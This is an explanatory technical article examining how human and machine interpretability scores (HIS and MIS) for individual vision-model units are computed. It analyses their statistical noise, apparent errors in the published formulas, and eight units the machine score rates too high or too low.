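# When a neuron's most and least activating examples mislead: units that automatic interpretability scores rate too high or too low against human ratings

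## How a unit is explained by its extreme examples and scored

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of small calculations, each of which produces a number. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside these networks, including what individual numbers respond to. Their most common method is to run a large dataset through the network, record the number that one calculation produces for each example, and look at the examples where it was highest and lowest. If the highest examples have something in common, that becomes the explanation. Researchers then score the explanation by measuring how well a person, or a program in the person's place, can use the same examples to predict the number on new inputs. Both the examples and the score can be misleading.

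If the activation of a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, rose with the amount of feather in a picture, the nine photographs that activate it most would nearly all show birds. The nine that activate it least might show bare walls or machinery. A viewer comparing the two sets would answer "birds", which is close, but could not tell whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the blue sky behind. Photographs have this basic weakness as explanations because the things in them seldom appear alone, which *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes with a similar feather example.

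A *unit* is one number that a network computes for each input. It may be a single neuron or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's numbers as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, a unit is usually a channel, meaning one filter's responses averaged over all positions in the image. A unit's *activation* is its value on a given input.

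An *exemplar* is a dataset example used to explain a unit because it activates the unit very strongly or very weakly. *Top exemplars* have the highest activations and *bottom exemplars* the lowest. In some layers, activations run well below zero, and the bottom exemplars are images with strongly negative activations. Other layers replace every negative value with zero, so their bottom exemplars may be just a few of the many images on which the unit is zero.

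A *query image* is an image that is not among the displayed exemplars, and the rater has to predict whether the unit's activation on it is high or low. A *polysemantic unit* responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nine top exemplars of such a unit may show a mixture or happen to show only cats.

### The two-choice task

Before 2020, many people had opinions about whether pictures of this kind help people understand a network's intermediate layers, but hardly anyone had measured it. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave people a *two-alternative forced choice* (2-AFC) task. Participants must pick one of two options, only one of which is correct, so guessing gives an average accuracy of 0.5.

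In a trial, the participant sees nine bottom exemplars on one side of the screen and nine top exemplars on the other. Between them are two query images, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant chooses the query image that belongs with the top exemplars by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to it, which also records their confidence. The screen then shows the correct answer.

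Both experiments used units from GoogLeNet, with ten participants in the first and 23 in the second. Borowski and colleagues mainly wanted to test synthetic images, which a computer generates by adjusting pixels to maximize the unit's activation, and they included ordinary photographs as a baseline. Participants chose correctly in 92% of trials when the exemplars were photographs and in 82% when they were synthetic images. Without exemplars, they did little better than chance. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, which later allowed researchers to recruit lay people in large numbers.

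The second experiment varied how many photographs participants saw. They answered correctly 73% of the time when they saw one top photograph and no bottom ones, and 91% of the time when they saw nine of each. Three participants said afterwards that the bottom images had been important to their decisions.

Borowski and colleagues wanted an upper bound on how useful such explanations can be, so they drew the query images from the extreme ends of the unit's range. They cautioned that the result may not carry over to images that activate the unit less extremely. In their notes on single units, easy units tended to show clear object parts or shapes, while difficult ones had diverse exemplars or patterns that matched no human concept. Yet on the difficult units, they wrote, "we are also often surprised that participants identified the correct image", and they could not explain why. A correct choice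 therefore shows that something in the images helped the participant, but not what it was.

### The IMI dataset and the human score

Three years later, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the task on nine networks instead of one, and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, instead of in a laboratory. The nine image models range from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some are convolutional networks and others are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. The researchers tested whether people understand the units of larger or newer models better. They found no such advantage, and no model beat GoogLeNet. The study also produced a set of human answers about 767 units, called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, or *IMI*, after ImageNet, the collection of more than a million labelled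 photographs that supplied the pictures.

For each model, the researchers chose 84 units, each by picking a random layer and then a random unit within it. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so sampling from all units at once would have favoured those layers.

To prepare 20 tasks for a unit, the procedure ranks the ImageNet training images by activation and takes the top 200. The first 180 become exemplars and the remaining 20 become query images, one for each task. The procedure then sorts the exemplars by activation into nine bands of 20 and gives each task one image from each band, so that no task gets a stronger set than another. The same steps at the other end of the ranking supply the bottom exemplars and the low query images. Raters therefore see only images from the top and bottom 200, out of more than a million, and the scores don't reflect what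 the unit does on the rest of ImageNet. A later experiment using query images with less extreme activations gave much lower scores.

Each worker first had to solve at least five practice trials, then did 40 real ones, with five obvious trials mixed in to catch random clicking. Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only experienced workers with an approval rate of at least 99%, and excluded anyone who failed more than one of the obvious trials, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time. They recruited until 63 people per model had passed. This gave 2,520 answers per model, or 30 for each of the 84 units, from ten tasks per unit answered by three people each. No worker saw the same unit twice.

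Of the roughly 133,000 answers collected, 76,000 passed the checks. *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the first release of the data, includes the rest in a separate file with a warning to use them with care.

The *Human Interpretability Score* (HIS) of a unit is the share of people's answers about it that are correct. If 24 of 30 people choose the right image, the HIS is 0.80. Each of the nine models averages about that score when the exemplars are photographs. With 30 answers, each answer changes the score by about 0.03, and chance alone can shift it by several times that amount.

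By design, HIS measures only whether people can tell two extreme images apart, not where in the image the unit responds or how strongly. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) had people predict where in a new image a sparse-autoencoder feature would activate. Features of self-supervised and foundation models were consistently harder to predict than those of models trained on labels. IMI is still the reference for comparing people with an automatic score, because the program that produces the score performs the same 2-AFC task.

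### The machine score

Human answers are expensive. The IMI experiments cost about 12,000 US dollars, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a small network, would cost around 25,000 dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a short calculation, the *Machine Interpretability Score* (MIS), and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models.

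The method matches pictures by how alike they look, using *DreamSim*, a learned measure of visual similarity. DreamSim passes each image through several vision networks, which turn it into a long list of numbers. It then compares two lists by their cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposed. Its developers tuned the networks on human judgements of which images resemble each other. DreamSim receives only the pictures the person sees, with no information about the unit.

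Call the high query image q⁺ and the low one q⁻, the set of nine top exemplars E⁺ and the set of nine bottom exemplars E⁻. The first step is to average the similarity f between a query image and the nine exemplars in a set:

s(q, E) = (1/9) × the sum of f(q, e) over the nine exemplars e in E

Next, for each query image, comes the question of how much more it resembles the top set than the bottom set:

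Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

The program is right if Δ₊ is larger than Δ₋, that is, if the high query image leans further towards the top exemplars than the low one does. To turn the size of that lead into a probability, the formula uses the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 as x grows. As printed, it reads:

p = σ(α × (Δ₊ − Δ₋)), with α = 0.16

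MIS is the average of p over 20 tasks for the same unit. The constant α sets how sharply confidence rises with the difference in similarity, and is the only number Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human data. They tuned it on a random 5% of the IMI units so that the machine scores would cover roughly the same range as the human ones.

Suppose that in one task the related pictures have an average similarity of 0.60 and the unrelated ones 0.25.

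| | Nine top exemplars | Nine bottom exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| High query image | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Low query image | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Then Δ₊ is 0.35 and Δ₋ is −0.35, a difference of 0.70. A person would find this task easy, but 0.16 times 0.70 is 0.112, and the sigmoid of 0.112 is only 0.53.

The printed formula can't produce the scores the paper reports. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so Δ₊ − Δ₋ can't exceed 4, and no unit could score above σ(0.16 × 4), or about 0.65. If similarities between photographs stay above zero, the limit falls to 0.58. Yet the same paper gives averages of 0.80 to 0.91 for whole models and 0.99 for the easiest units. Using distances (one minus the cosine) instead of similarities wouldn't help, since that only reverses the sign of the difference. Most likely, the actual calculation divides by α instead of multiplying. Dividing by a small constant, often called a temperature,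 is a standard way to sharpen a sigmoid, and it would give scores that cover the human range, which was the purpose of fitting α. The error, if it is one, was already in the February 2024 preprint, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, which has the same multiplication and the same 0.16.

The calculations from here on divide the lead by 0.16. In the example, the lead is 0.70, and 0.70/0.16 is 4.4. The sigmoid of 4.4 is 0.99, in line with the reported scores. A lead of 0.085 gives a probability of 0.63, and no lead gives 0.5.

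### What the formula can and cannot pick up

Writing out the two differences shows which comparisons count:

Δ₊ − Δ₋ = s(q⁺, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺)

A close match between the low query image and the bottom exemplars raises the score exactly as much as an equally close match at the top. People can also use either end of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a participant can recognise the pattern of the top exemplars in one query image and choose it, or recognise the pattern of the bottom exemplars in one query image and choose the other. Someone who uses the bottom exemplars this way needs no idea of what activates the unit. A high HIS or MIS therefore means that at least one end of the range has a recognisable look, but it doesn't show which end.

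MIS also differs from HIS in averaging confidence rather than counting correct choices. If a unit's 20 tasks all had a small positive lead of 0.05, the program would choose the right image every time, for a hit rate of 1.0, but each p would be 0.58, so the MIS would also be 0.58. If people notice the small difference between the images, they will also score close to 1.0. The formula uses the same α for every unit in every model, with no adjustment for units that respond to subtle visual features.

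Averaging over nine exemplars can have a related effect, lowering p when some of them don't fit. If only three of the nine exemplars in each set of the same example resemble the matching query image, as could happen with a polysemantic unit, the average similarity to the matching set drops from 0.60 to about 0.37, the lead shrinks from 0.70 to 0.23, and p falls from 0.99 to 0.81. A person can ignore the six pictures that don't fit and answer from the three that do, but the formula averages all nine.

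Zimmermann and colleagues caution that MIS depends on the kind of explanation as well as the unit. A unit with a high score for photographs may have a low one for synthetic images.

### How well the machine score follows people

The first check compares whole models. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged HIS and MIS over the units of each IMI model and found a correlation of 0.98. This is less informative than it looks. The comparison has 14 points because two of the nine models appear in several settings. These seem to be versions of the task with less extreme query images, where human scores drop steeply, and a few very low points make a high correlation easier to reach. Averages also hide errors that cancel out, so a measure can rank models well and still judge single units poorly. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, the agreement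 across models stayed about as good, but the agreement across single units became clearly worse.

For single units, the correlation between MIS and HIS is 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that even an excellent measure would reach only about 0.82 because the number of human answers is limited, so by their account there is little left to gain without more human data. For a plot in the preprint, they sorted the units by MIS into 20 equal groups of about 38 and averaged HIS within each group, which raised the correlation to 0.99. The plot is good evidence that MIS is right on average at every level of the scale, but it can't show whether MIS is right for a particular unit, because averaging hides individual errors.

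As a stricter test, Zimmermann and colleagues used MIS to predict human scores before collecting them. They computed MIS for all the units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, that IMI had not covered. From each model they took the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The highest-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both models, and the lowest-scoring units averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 new participants on Mechanical Turk did the 2-AFC task with these units. People did best on the units with the highest MIS and worst on those with the lowest, with IMI's randomly chosen units in between, and the group averages were close to the predicted values. Across the new units, the correlation between MIS and human scores was 0.85.

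This is the best evidence for MIS, because the program could easily have been wrong. However, the test used only units with the highest and lowest scores. That widens the spread of scores, which tends to raise a correlation, and it leaves out the units in the middle, where most of the doubtful cases should lie.

Together, the checks justify using MIS to compare models, layers or large groups of units, but they give weaker support for using it to judge a single unit. With a correlation of 0.80, some units can still have an MIS well above their human rating (*overrated* units) or well below it (*underrated* units), and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published eight such units. They also warn that developers who optimise for the score may produce models that score very well but remain hard for people to understand.

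For text, a language model usually reads excerpts on which a unit is active, writes a short explanation of what they share, and then uses that explanation to predict how the unit behaves on other text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names two dominant systems: one from OpenAI, in which GPT-4 simulates the unit's activations from the explanation, and one from the research group EleutherAI, which cuts the cost about 150-fold by asking a model only to detect the text that activates the unit.

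## How large a gap between the machine score and people is informative

The meaning of a gap between MIS and HIS depends on how much HIS varies by chance and on how many units someone looked through to find the gap. Suppose a unit has an MIS of 0.80, and 18 of 30 people chose the right image, for a HIS of 0.60. The program seems to have overrated the unit, but if another 30 people had done the same tasks, perhaps 22 or 25 would have been right, and most of the gap would have disappeared.

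### The chance error in 30 answers

Treat each answer about a unit as the toss of a weighted coin that comes up correct with probability p. The share of correct answers among n tosses varies around p, and the standard deviation of that variation is the *standard error*:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.80 and n = 30, the standard error is √(0.16/30), or 0.073. About three-quarters of such units will have between 22 and 26 correct answers, and fewer than one in 25 will have a measured score more than 0.15 away from the true score. The standard error is larger for harder units (0.091 at p = 0.50) and smaller for easier ones (0.055 at p = 0.90).

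Zimmermann and colleagues chose to collect 30 answers per unit for IMI because they accepted a standard deviation of 0.1 in a single unit's score. They wanted to compare models, and they regarded a difference of 0.1 between two models as large enough to matter in practice. Averaging over 84 units reduces the error from having so few answers per unit to less than 0.01, so the data work well for comparing models but are much weaker evidence about any one unit.

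A gap of 0.15 would be suspicious in a unit picked in advance, but it is routine among 767 units. Suppose every unit had a true score of 0.80 and MIS matched it exactly. Under the normal approximation, the largest error in one direction would be about 3.2 standard errors, or 0.23. The exact binomial calculation gives a slightly larger error on the low side, where the lowest-scoring unit would typically have 16 or 17 correct answers, for a HIS of 0.53 or 0.57. On the high side the error can't exceed 0.20, because HIS stops at 1.0, and about one of the 767 units would reach that limit.

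Even a flawless program would appear to overrate its worst unit by about a quarter of the scale. In this imaginary dataset, chance becomes a poor explanation only when a HIS falls to 14 out of 30, a gap of 0.33, because the probability of finding even one such unit among the 767 is about 4%.

### Three people, the same pictures

These figures assume 30 independent answers, but the answers in IMI aren't fully independent, because three people answered each of a unit's ten tasks. (According to the appendix to the 2023 study, the researchers created 20 tasks and used 100 of them, presumably a misprint for 10.) If a task contains an unusually misleading query image, all three people may get it wrong, and their answers then carry little more information than one.

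If r is the correlation between two people's answers to the same task, then with three answers per task the standard error is √(1 + 2r) times what it would be if the answers were independent. If people always agree, r is 1 and the unit has in effect only ten independent answers.

| Agreement on the same task | Standard error at p = 0.80 | Largest shortfall to expect among 767 units |
|---|---|---|
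| None beyond chance (r = 0) | 0.073 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| Moderate (r = 0.3) | 0.092 | about 0.3 |
| Complete (r = 1) | 0.126 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

People won't reach the limit in the last row, but their answers will probably agree somewhat, since some pairs of images are harder than others. *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* contains the individual answers, so anyone with the data can calculate r.

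The machine and human scores may also rest on different images. MIS averages 20 tasks per unit, twice as many as people saw. Zimmermann and colleagues built those tasks the same way as IMI's, but that method assigns exemplars to tasks at random. If the difficulty of a unit's tasks varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over ten of them will typically differ from the average over all 20 by about 0.045. Collecting more human answers to the same ten tasks wouldn't remove that difference.

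Zimmermann and colleagues also recalculated MIS for GoogLeNet with fewer tasks. The score stabilized as the number of tasks approached 20, but more slowly when each added task changed the images in all the others, as happens in practice.

### Choosing the worst mismatches after the fact

Picking the units with the largest gaps between MIS and HIS favours those on which the program was somewhat wrong and chance variation in the 30 people's answers widened the gap. The gap then overstates the program's error, and the units picked aren't necessarily the ones MIS misjudges most.

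Suppose the real errors of MIS have a standard deviation of 0.05, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.073 to HIS. The variances are then 0.0025 and 0.0053, so only roughly a third of the variation in the gaps is real. A unit picked out for a gap of 0.25 would have, on average, a real error of about 0.08, which is also the expected gap if 30 new people did the tasks. Some units would keep most of their gap and others would lose all of it, but the first set of answers can't show which.

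For the follow-up experiment on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues chose units by MIS alone, so luck in the human answers couldn't affect the choice. But they chose the eight mismatched units from the plot of MIS against the HIS values they already had, to show where MIS falls short.

Measuring those eight units again would be cheap. Ten of each unit's 20 tasks in IMI were set aside for a later experiment, so new participants could do these as well as the ten already used. Nine answers per task would give 180 per unit and reduce the standard error to 0.03 or less. If the gap were still 0.20, it would almost certainly be real. At about 12 cents an answer, the rate implied by the cost estimate for testing all of GoogLeNet, this would cost about 22 dollars per unit, provided that each worker also answered questions about enough other units to fill a session.

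Better statistical methods can reduce the number of extra answers needed. *Beyond Top Activations* addresses the same kind of noise in crowd workers' ratings of automatically generated explanations. It combines the ratings with a Bayesian method, which cut the number needed per input to about a third.

### Scores below 0.5

A HIS below 0.5 means that people chose the wrong image more often than they would have by guessing. If this isn't due to chance, the exemplars are misleading people. This could happen with a unit that activates strongly for very dark and very bright photographs and weakly for those in between. Someone who noticed only the average brightness of the top exemplars would look for a picture of medium brightness and choose the query image with low activation. Looking at the bottom exemplars, which are all of medium brightness, would reveal the pattern.

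The program can hardly make this mistake consistently. The query images rank just behind the exemplars at each end of the range, so the two groups should look much alike. If DreamSim's list of numbers for each image is scaled to length one, and m⁺ and m⁻ are the average lists for the top and bottom images, the expected lead in the MIS formula is the squared distance between these averages, |m⁺ − m⁻|², which is never negative. Single tasks can still go wrong, but over many tasks the lead should average zero or more.

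The published scores don't show that people reliably get any unit in IMI wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues plot all the units in the workshop version of their paper, and the HIS axis starts at 0.3, or nine correct answers out of 30. Guessing produces nine or fewer about 2% of the time, so if 50 units were impossible to understand, one of them would probably score that low. To be confident that people reliably get a particular unit wrong, after searching through 767, one would need a HIS of about 0.13, or four correct answers, and no unit on the plot comes close. The evidence is weaker still if people tend to agree with each other. If all three people always gave the same answer to a task, guessing would produce a score of 0.3 or lower 17% of the time. A unit that scores 0.3 is therefore better described as one that people don't understand than as one that misleads them.

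### What a noise ceiling of 0.82 means

Noise in the human answers also limits how well any program can match them across all units. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues) describes the same limit, called the *noise ceiling*, for programs that predict brain scans. MIS correlates with HIS at 0.80, and Zimmermann and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.82.

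The calculation they describe can't have produced that number. It simulates 30 new answers for each unit, each correct with probability equal to the unit's HIS, then correlates MIS with the simulated scores, and repeats this 1,000 times. But the simulated scores are the original ones with more noise added. MIS should correlate with them less strongly than with the originals, so the result should be below 0.80.

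A ceiling should leave MIS out and compare HIS with a resampled copy of itself. Perhaps Zimmermann and colleagues did this and described it wrongly. Even then, the ceiling would be too high, because this method treats the noisy HIS values as true ones. Chance has raised some units' scores and lowered others, so the observed scores are more spread out than the true scores, and noise obscures a wider spread less.

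The size of the bias follows from two quantities, the variance V of the observed scores and the variance N that chance adds:

HIS against its resampled copy: √(V/(V + N))

true scores against HIS: √((V − N)/V)

If the first is 0.82, N must be 0.49 times V, and the second is only 0.72. MIS, at 0.80, would then have scored higher than a program given every true score. That could happen only if real answers were much less random than coin tosses, for instance because a unit's ten tasks differ greatly in difficulty and MIS reflects those differences. More likely, 0.82 comes from some other calculation.

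One possibility is the correlation between two resampled copies, both noisy, which equals V/(V + N). If that is 0.82, N is 0.22 times V and the corrected ceiling is 0.88. This would fit Zimmermann and colleagues' pilot study, where scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. With that spread and an average of 0.80, two resampled copies would correlate at about 0.83. Confirming this would require checking the code, because the published description is unclear on this point.

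The amount of error left in MIS depends on which ceiling is correct. Taken at face value, a ceiling of 0.82 means that MIS correlates at 0.98 with the true scores and that its real errors have a standard deviation of about 0.02. With a ceiling of 0.88, the correlation is 0.91 and the standard deviation is about 0.05, the value used in the calculation above. About two of the 767 units would then have a true error of more than 0.15. *Question about interpretation of noise ceiling*, a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, recommends better experiments when a model reaches a ceiling far below 1, because the existing data can no longer be used to find the model's remaining faults.

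MIS may well be badly wrong about a few units in IMI, even if it is close to the ceiling. But if it scored all 767 units correctly, the largest gap would still be about 0.25 by chance. Telling a scoring error from chance requires new answers, or something in the unit's images that would lead people and the program to different choices.

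## Eight image-model units that the machine score rates too high or too low

Zimmermann and colleagues published eight mismatched units. The MIS is higher than the HIS for four of them and lower for the other four. For each unit, the appendix shows the 20 images that activate it most and the 20 that activate it least.

| MIS compared with people | Model | Layer | Unit | Place in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
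| Too high | CLIP ViT-B32 | resblocks_3_mlp_c_proj | 573 | fourth of 12 blocks |
| Too high | DenseNet-201 | block3_layer10_norm1 | 138 | third of four blocks |
| Too high | DenseNet-201 | block3_layer29_conv1 | 39 | third of four blocks |
| Too high | DenseNet-201 | block3_layer35_norm2 | 123 | third of four blocks |
| Too low | CLIP ResNet-50 | layer4_1_conv2 | 430 | last of four stages |
| Too low | DenseNet-201 | block3_layer48_conv2 | 21 | third of four blocks |
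| Too low | DenseNet-201 | block3_layer48_norm1 | 1369 | third of four blocks |
| Too low | ViT-B32 | block0_norm2 | 358 | first of 12 blocks |

CLIP models learn from images paired with captions. The two ViT models are vision transformers, which divide each image into patches, here of 32 by 32 pixels. DenseNet-201 is a convolutional network in which each layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block.

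The captions name the units but give neither their scores nor a cause for the mismatch. Zimmermann and colleagues plot MIS against HIS for every unit in IMI on the project's website, but they don't discuss these eight there. Chance in the human answers may explain part of some of the gaps. Any other explanation is an inference from the formula, the task and related experiments.

The 20 top images are also only the highest of the nine bands from which IMI draws its exemplars, so in each task a participant saw one of them with eight lower-ranked images. A unit could look coherent in its top 20 images but much less so by rank 150. The figures don't include the query images.

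### What the units have in common

Five of the eight units come from DenseNet-201, one of nine models. In a random draw of eight units, the chance of getting five or more from the same model would be below 1%. However, Zimmermann and colleagues don't describe how they chose among the mismatched units, so the concentration may reflect their choice. MIS is too high for three of the DenseNet units and too low for two, so the errors for this network go in both directions. The same is true for normalization layers, which rescale values and contain two of the four units rated too high and two of the four rated too low.

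Going by the layer names, most of the underrated units come later in their networks than the overrated ones. That would make sense if people were better than DreamSim at recognising whole objects, which later layers tend to respond to. But unit 1369's layer name is misleading. Each layer in a DenseNet-201 block adds 32 channels to the stack it received, and the next layer starts by normalizing the whole stack. The third block begins with 256 channels, so channel 1369 in layer 48 is a rescaled copy of one that layer 35 produced. Rescaling multiplies a channel by one constant and adds another, which either preserves the order of the images or reverses it. Unit 1369 therefore has the same extreme images as a channel from layer 35, which also contains one of the overrated units, so depth explains little across so few units.

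As their names show, all eight units come before any step that replaces negative values with zero. Their bottom exemplars should therefore be images with extreme activations, so an arbitrary choice of exemplars from a large group of zeros is unlikely to explain the misleading scores.

### A small lead that is always right

Because MIS averages confidence, a small lead keeps the score low even if the program chooses correctly every time. A constant lead of 0.10 gives an MIS of σ(0.10/0.16), or 0.65. A lead of 0.20 gives 0.78, and a lead of 0.35 gives 0.90.

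Variation in the lead across tasks has little effect on MIS but a large effect on the number of correct choices. Suppose two units both have an average lead of 0.10, and their leads are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of the lead | Tasks the program gets right | MIS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 69% | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.65 |

Most units with a small average lead probably resemble the one in the first row. Zimmermann and colleagues found that HIS follows MIS closely when they average over groups of units, so people usually do find units with a low MIS hard. The formula would underrate the exceptions, which are units with a small lead that hardly varies.

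A unit that responds to film grain might be one of them. Its top exemplars could show anything from dogs to bridges, and DreamSim would rate most pairs as unrelated because their subjects differ. The shared grain might still raise the similarity a little in every task. A person who noticed the grain would have an easy rule that worked equally well however small the grain's effect on DreamSim's scores.

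### Exemplars with more than one theme

Averaging over nine exemplars can likewise lower the score of a polysemantic unit. Suppose matching pictures have a similarity of 0.60, unrelated pictures have 0.25, and the bottom exemplars resemble neither query image. If every top exemplar matches the high query image, the lead is 0.35 and the probability is 0.90. If the unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts and the high query image shows a cat, only about half of the top exemplars will match.

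| How the formula combines the nine similarities | Similarity to the top exemplars | Lead | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | 0.425 | 0.175 | 0.75 |
| Best match only | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Using only the best match would be closer to how people can ignore pictures that don't fit, but it would make the score noisier. If the similarities of unrelated pictures are independent and normally distributed, the highest of nine has a standard deviation about 1.8 times that of their average. A single bottom exemplar that happens to share the high query image's background could then outweigh everything else.

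Rare themes are hard for people to match too. If only a ninth of a unit's top images show cars, about 35% of tasks will have no car among the nine top exemplars. When the high query image in one of those tasks shows a car, the participant has no top exemplar to match it with. Averaging should therefore cause the most underrating when a unit has two or three themes that are all common.

There is some evidence that people notice separate themes that an overall average obscures. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) represented a unit by the numbers a large vision model computes for its top exemplars. They used these numbers to calculate several measures of how understandable a unit is, then compared the measures with the judgements of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers.

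In one of their studies, participants looked at the 20 image patches that activate a unit most and decided whether they had one theme, two, three or more, or none. Each of the 28 tasks also included a control question, which showed patches from either one clear unit or two clear units mixed together. Dreyer and colleagues discarded results with less than 72% accuracy on the control questions, leaving 85 of 108. They then compared three ways of predicting the answers about the real units:

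- the average similarity between all pairs of exemplars
- the increase in that similarity after an algorithm splits the exemplars into two groups
- the dissimilarity between the averages of the two groups

The dissimilarity between the two groups generally followed people's answers significantly better than the other measures did. This suggests that, as a compromise, MIS could split each set of exemplars into groups and compare the query image with the nearest group. In the cats-and-cars example, that would bring the probability back to about 0.90 while still averaging over four or five pictures.

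Averaging sometimes helps, though. In another study by Dreyer and colleagues, people rated how similar the exemplars of different units were. Averaging each set first predicted these ratings better than comparing pictures one pair at a time. An average reduces the effect of irrelevant backgrounds, which helps as long as the pictures in a set have a common theme.

### Details that a whole-image comparison misses

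DreamSim compares whole photographs, but a unit may respond to something that fills only a small part of each one. If the top exemplars show a kitchen, a street and a portrait that each contain a small round dial, a person may notice the dial and look for it in the query images. DreamSim's similarity scores would mostly reflect the differences between the three scenes.

As a crude illustration, suppose similarity grows in proportion to the matching area. A detail that fills a tenth of the frame would then raise the similarity from 0.25 to 0.285. If nothing else differs between the images, the lead is 0.035 and the probability is 0.55, hardly better than guessing.

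Three of the four underrated units are in convolutional networks, where averaging a channel's response over the whole image limits how often this can happen. A photograph in which the channel responds to one small spot reaches the top 200 only if that response is very strong, so images in which the pattern covers a large area tend to rank higher.

As indirect evidence, Zimmermann and colleagues tested in the 2023 IMI study whether people find a unit easier to interpret when its response peaks clearly at one place in the image than when it is spread out. They found no meaningful relation, so a narrowly localized response doesn't seem to be a problem for people. If it is a problem for DreamSim, HIS should exceed MIS by more for units with a sharper peak, which researchers could check with existing data.

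Dreyer and colleagues avoid much of the problem by cropping. They trace how much each part of an image contributed to a unit's activation and cut away the areas that contributed less than 1% of the maximum. Their participants judged these cropped patches, whereas in IMI both people and DreamSim received the full photographs.

### Likenesses that people overlook

Overrating needs a different explanation, because a faint resemblance can't produce a high MIS. A score of 0.90 requires a lead of about 0.35 in every task, or larger leads in some tasks to offset smaller ones in others. The images at one or both ends of the unit's range must therefore be clearly alike by DreamSim's measure, even though many people still choose wrongly.

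The top exemplars might be alike only in colour or layout, such as a greenish tint, a horizon at the same height or one pale object in front of a dark background. Participants who look for a shared object won't find one, and some may settle on a coincidence, such as three pictures that happen to contain people. The difficult units in Borowski and colleagues' experiments often had exemplars of this kind. Or only the bottom exemplars might be alike, and some participants may not study those closely.

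Careless answers can't account for much of the gap. If a tenth of all answers were random clicks, a unit that everyone understood would score 0.95 instead of 1.0. Each worker also answered questions about many different units, so careless workers would lower all the scores by similar amounts.

DreamSim's scores could reflect a likeness that people can't see, even though its developers tuned it on human judgements of similarity, because judging whether two pictures look alike is a different task from working out what nine pictures have in common. Colin and colleagues measured how closely various vision models match people's fine-grained judgements of similarity. All the models matched them well, and the small differences between models didn't predict how easily people understood the models' features. Agreement with people about broad categories of meaning predicted this better. The result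 concerns the models that contain the features, not DreamSim, but it shows that a model can agree with people about what looks alike and still have features they find hard to understand.

People also disagree about similarity. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* uses a task in which people pick the odd one out of three images. Their answers vary so much that even a perfect model could predict only about 67% of them, and a model trained on such judgements reached 62%. A program tuned to typical judgements can therefore rely on a likeness that a particular person doesn't see.

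### How much depends on the similarity measure

Zimmermann and colleagues calculated MIS with three similarity measures, keeping the rest of the formula the same. LPIPS and DISTS use the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16, while DreamSim uses newer networks trained on larger datasets.

| Similarity measure | Correlation with HIS across models | Correlation with HIS across units |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | 0.50 |
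| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

For single units, LPIPS accounts for a quarter of the variation in HIS and DreamSim for almost two-thirds, based on the squared correlations. The constant 0.16 probably does not explain the difference, even though Zimmermann and colleagues fitted it for DreamSim. Rank correlations, which depend much less on the constant, are almost the same as the ordinary ones (0.52, 0.70 and 0.80).

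Many units that LPIPS rates badly must therefore have exemplars that resemble each other in ways a better measure detects. Some of the eight mismatches may have the same cause and disappear with a successor to DreamSim. But all three versions average over exemplars and over confidence, so comparing them doesn't show how much error the averaging causes. A better similarity measure wouldn't necessarily correct the score of a unit with several themes.

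### Whether the people or the program got it wrong

Calling a unit overrated or underrated assumes that the human score is correct. This is reasonable for the underrated units, because people who were guessing would get 24 or more of 30 answers right for fewer than one unit in 1,000. A high HIS therefore almost always means that the images contain a usable clue, and a program that gives the unit a low score fails to detect that clue or gives it too little weight.

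A low HIS is harder to interpret. The images may contain no clue, or they may contain one that the program uses and people miss. Each 2-AFC task has an objectively correct answer, because one query image activates the unit more than the other, so a program can choose correctly more often than people do.

Dreyer and colleagues observed this in a similar task. They picked two random units from the last layer before the output of an image classifier and made three sets of ten exemplars. One set came from the first unit. For the other two, they split the second unit's top 20 exemplars, assigning them alternately to each set. Participants had to find the set that didn't belong, then rate their confidence and how similar that set was to the others. The study had six versions with 50 tasks each, covering three classifiers.

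| | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% |
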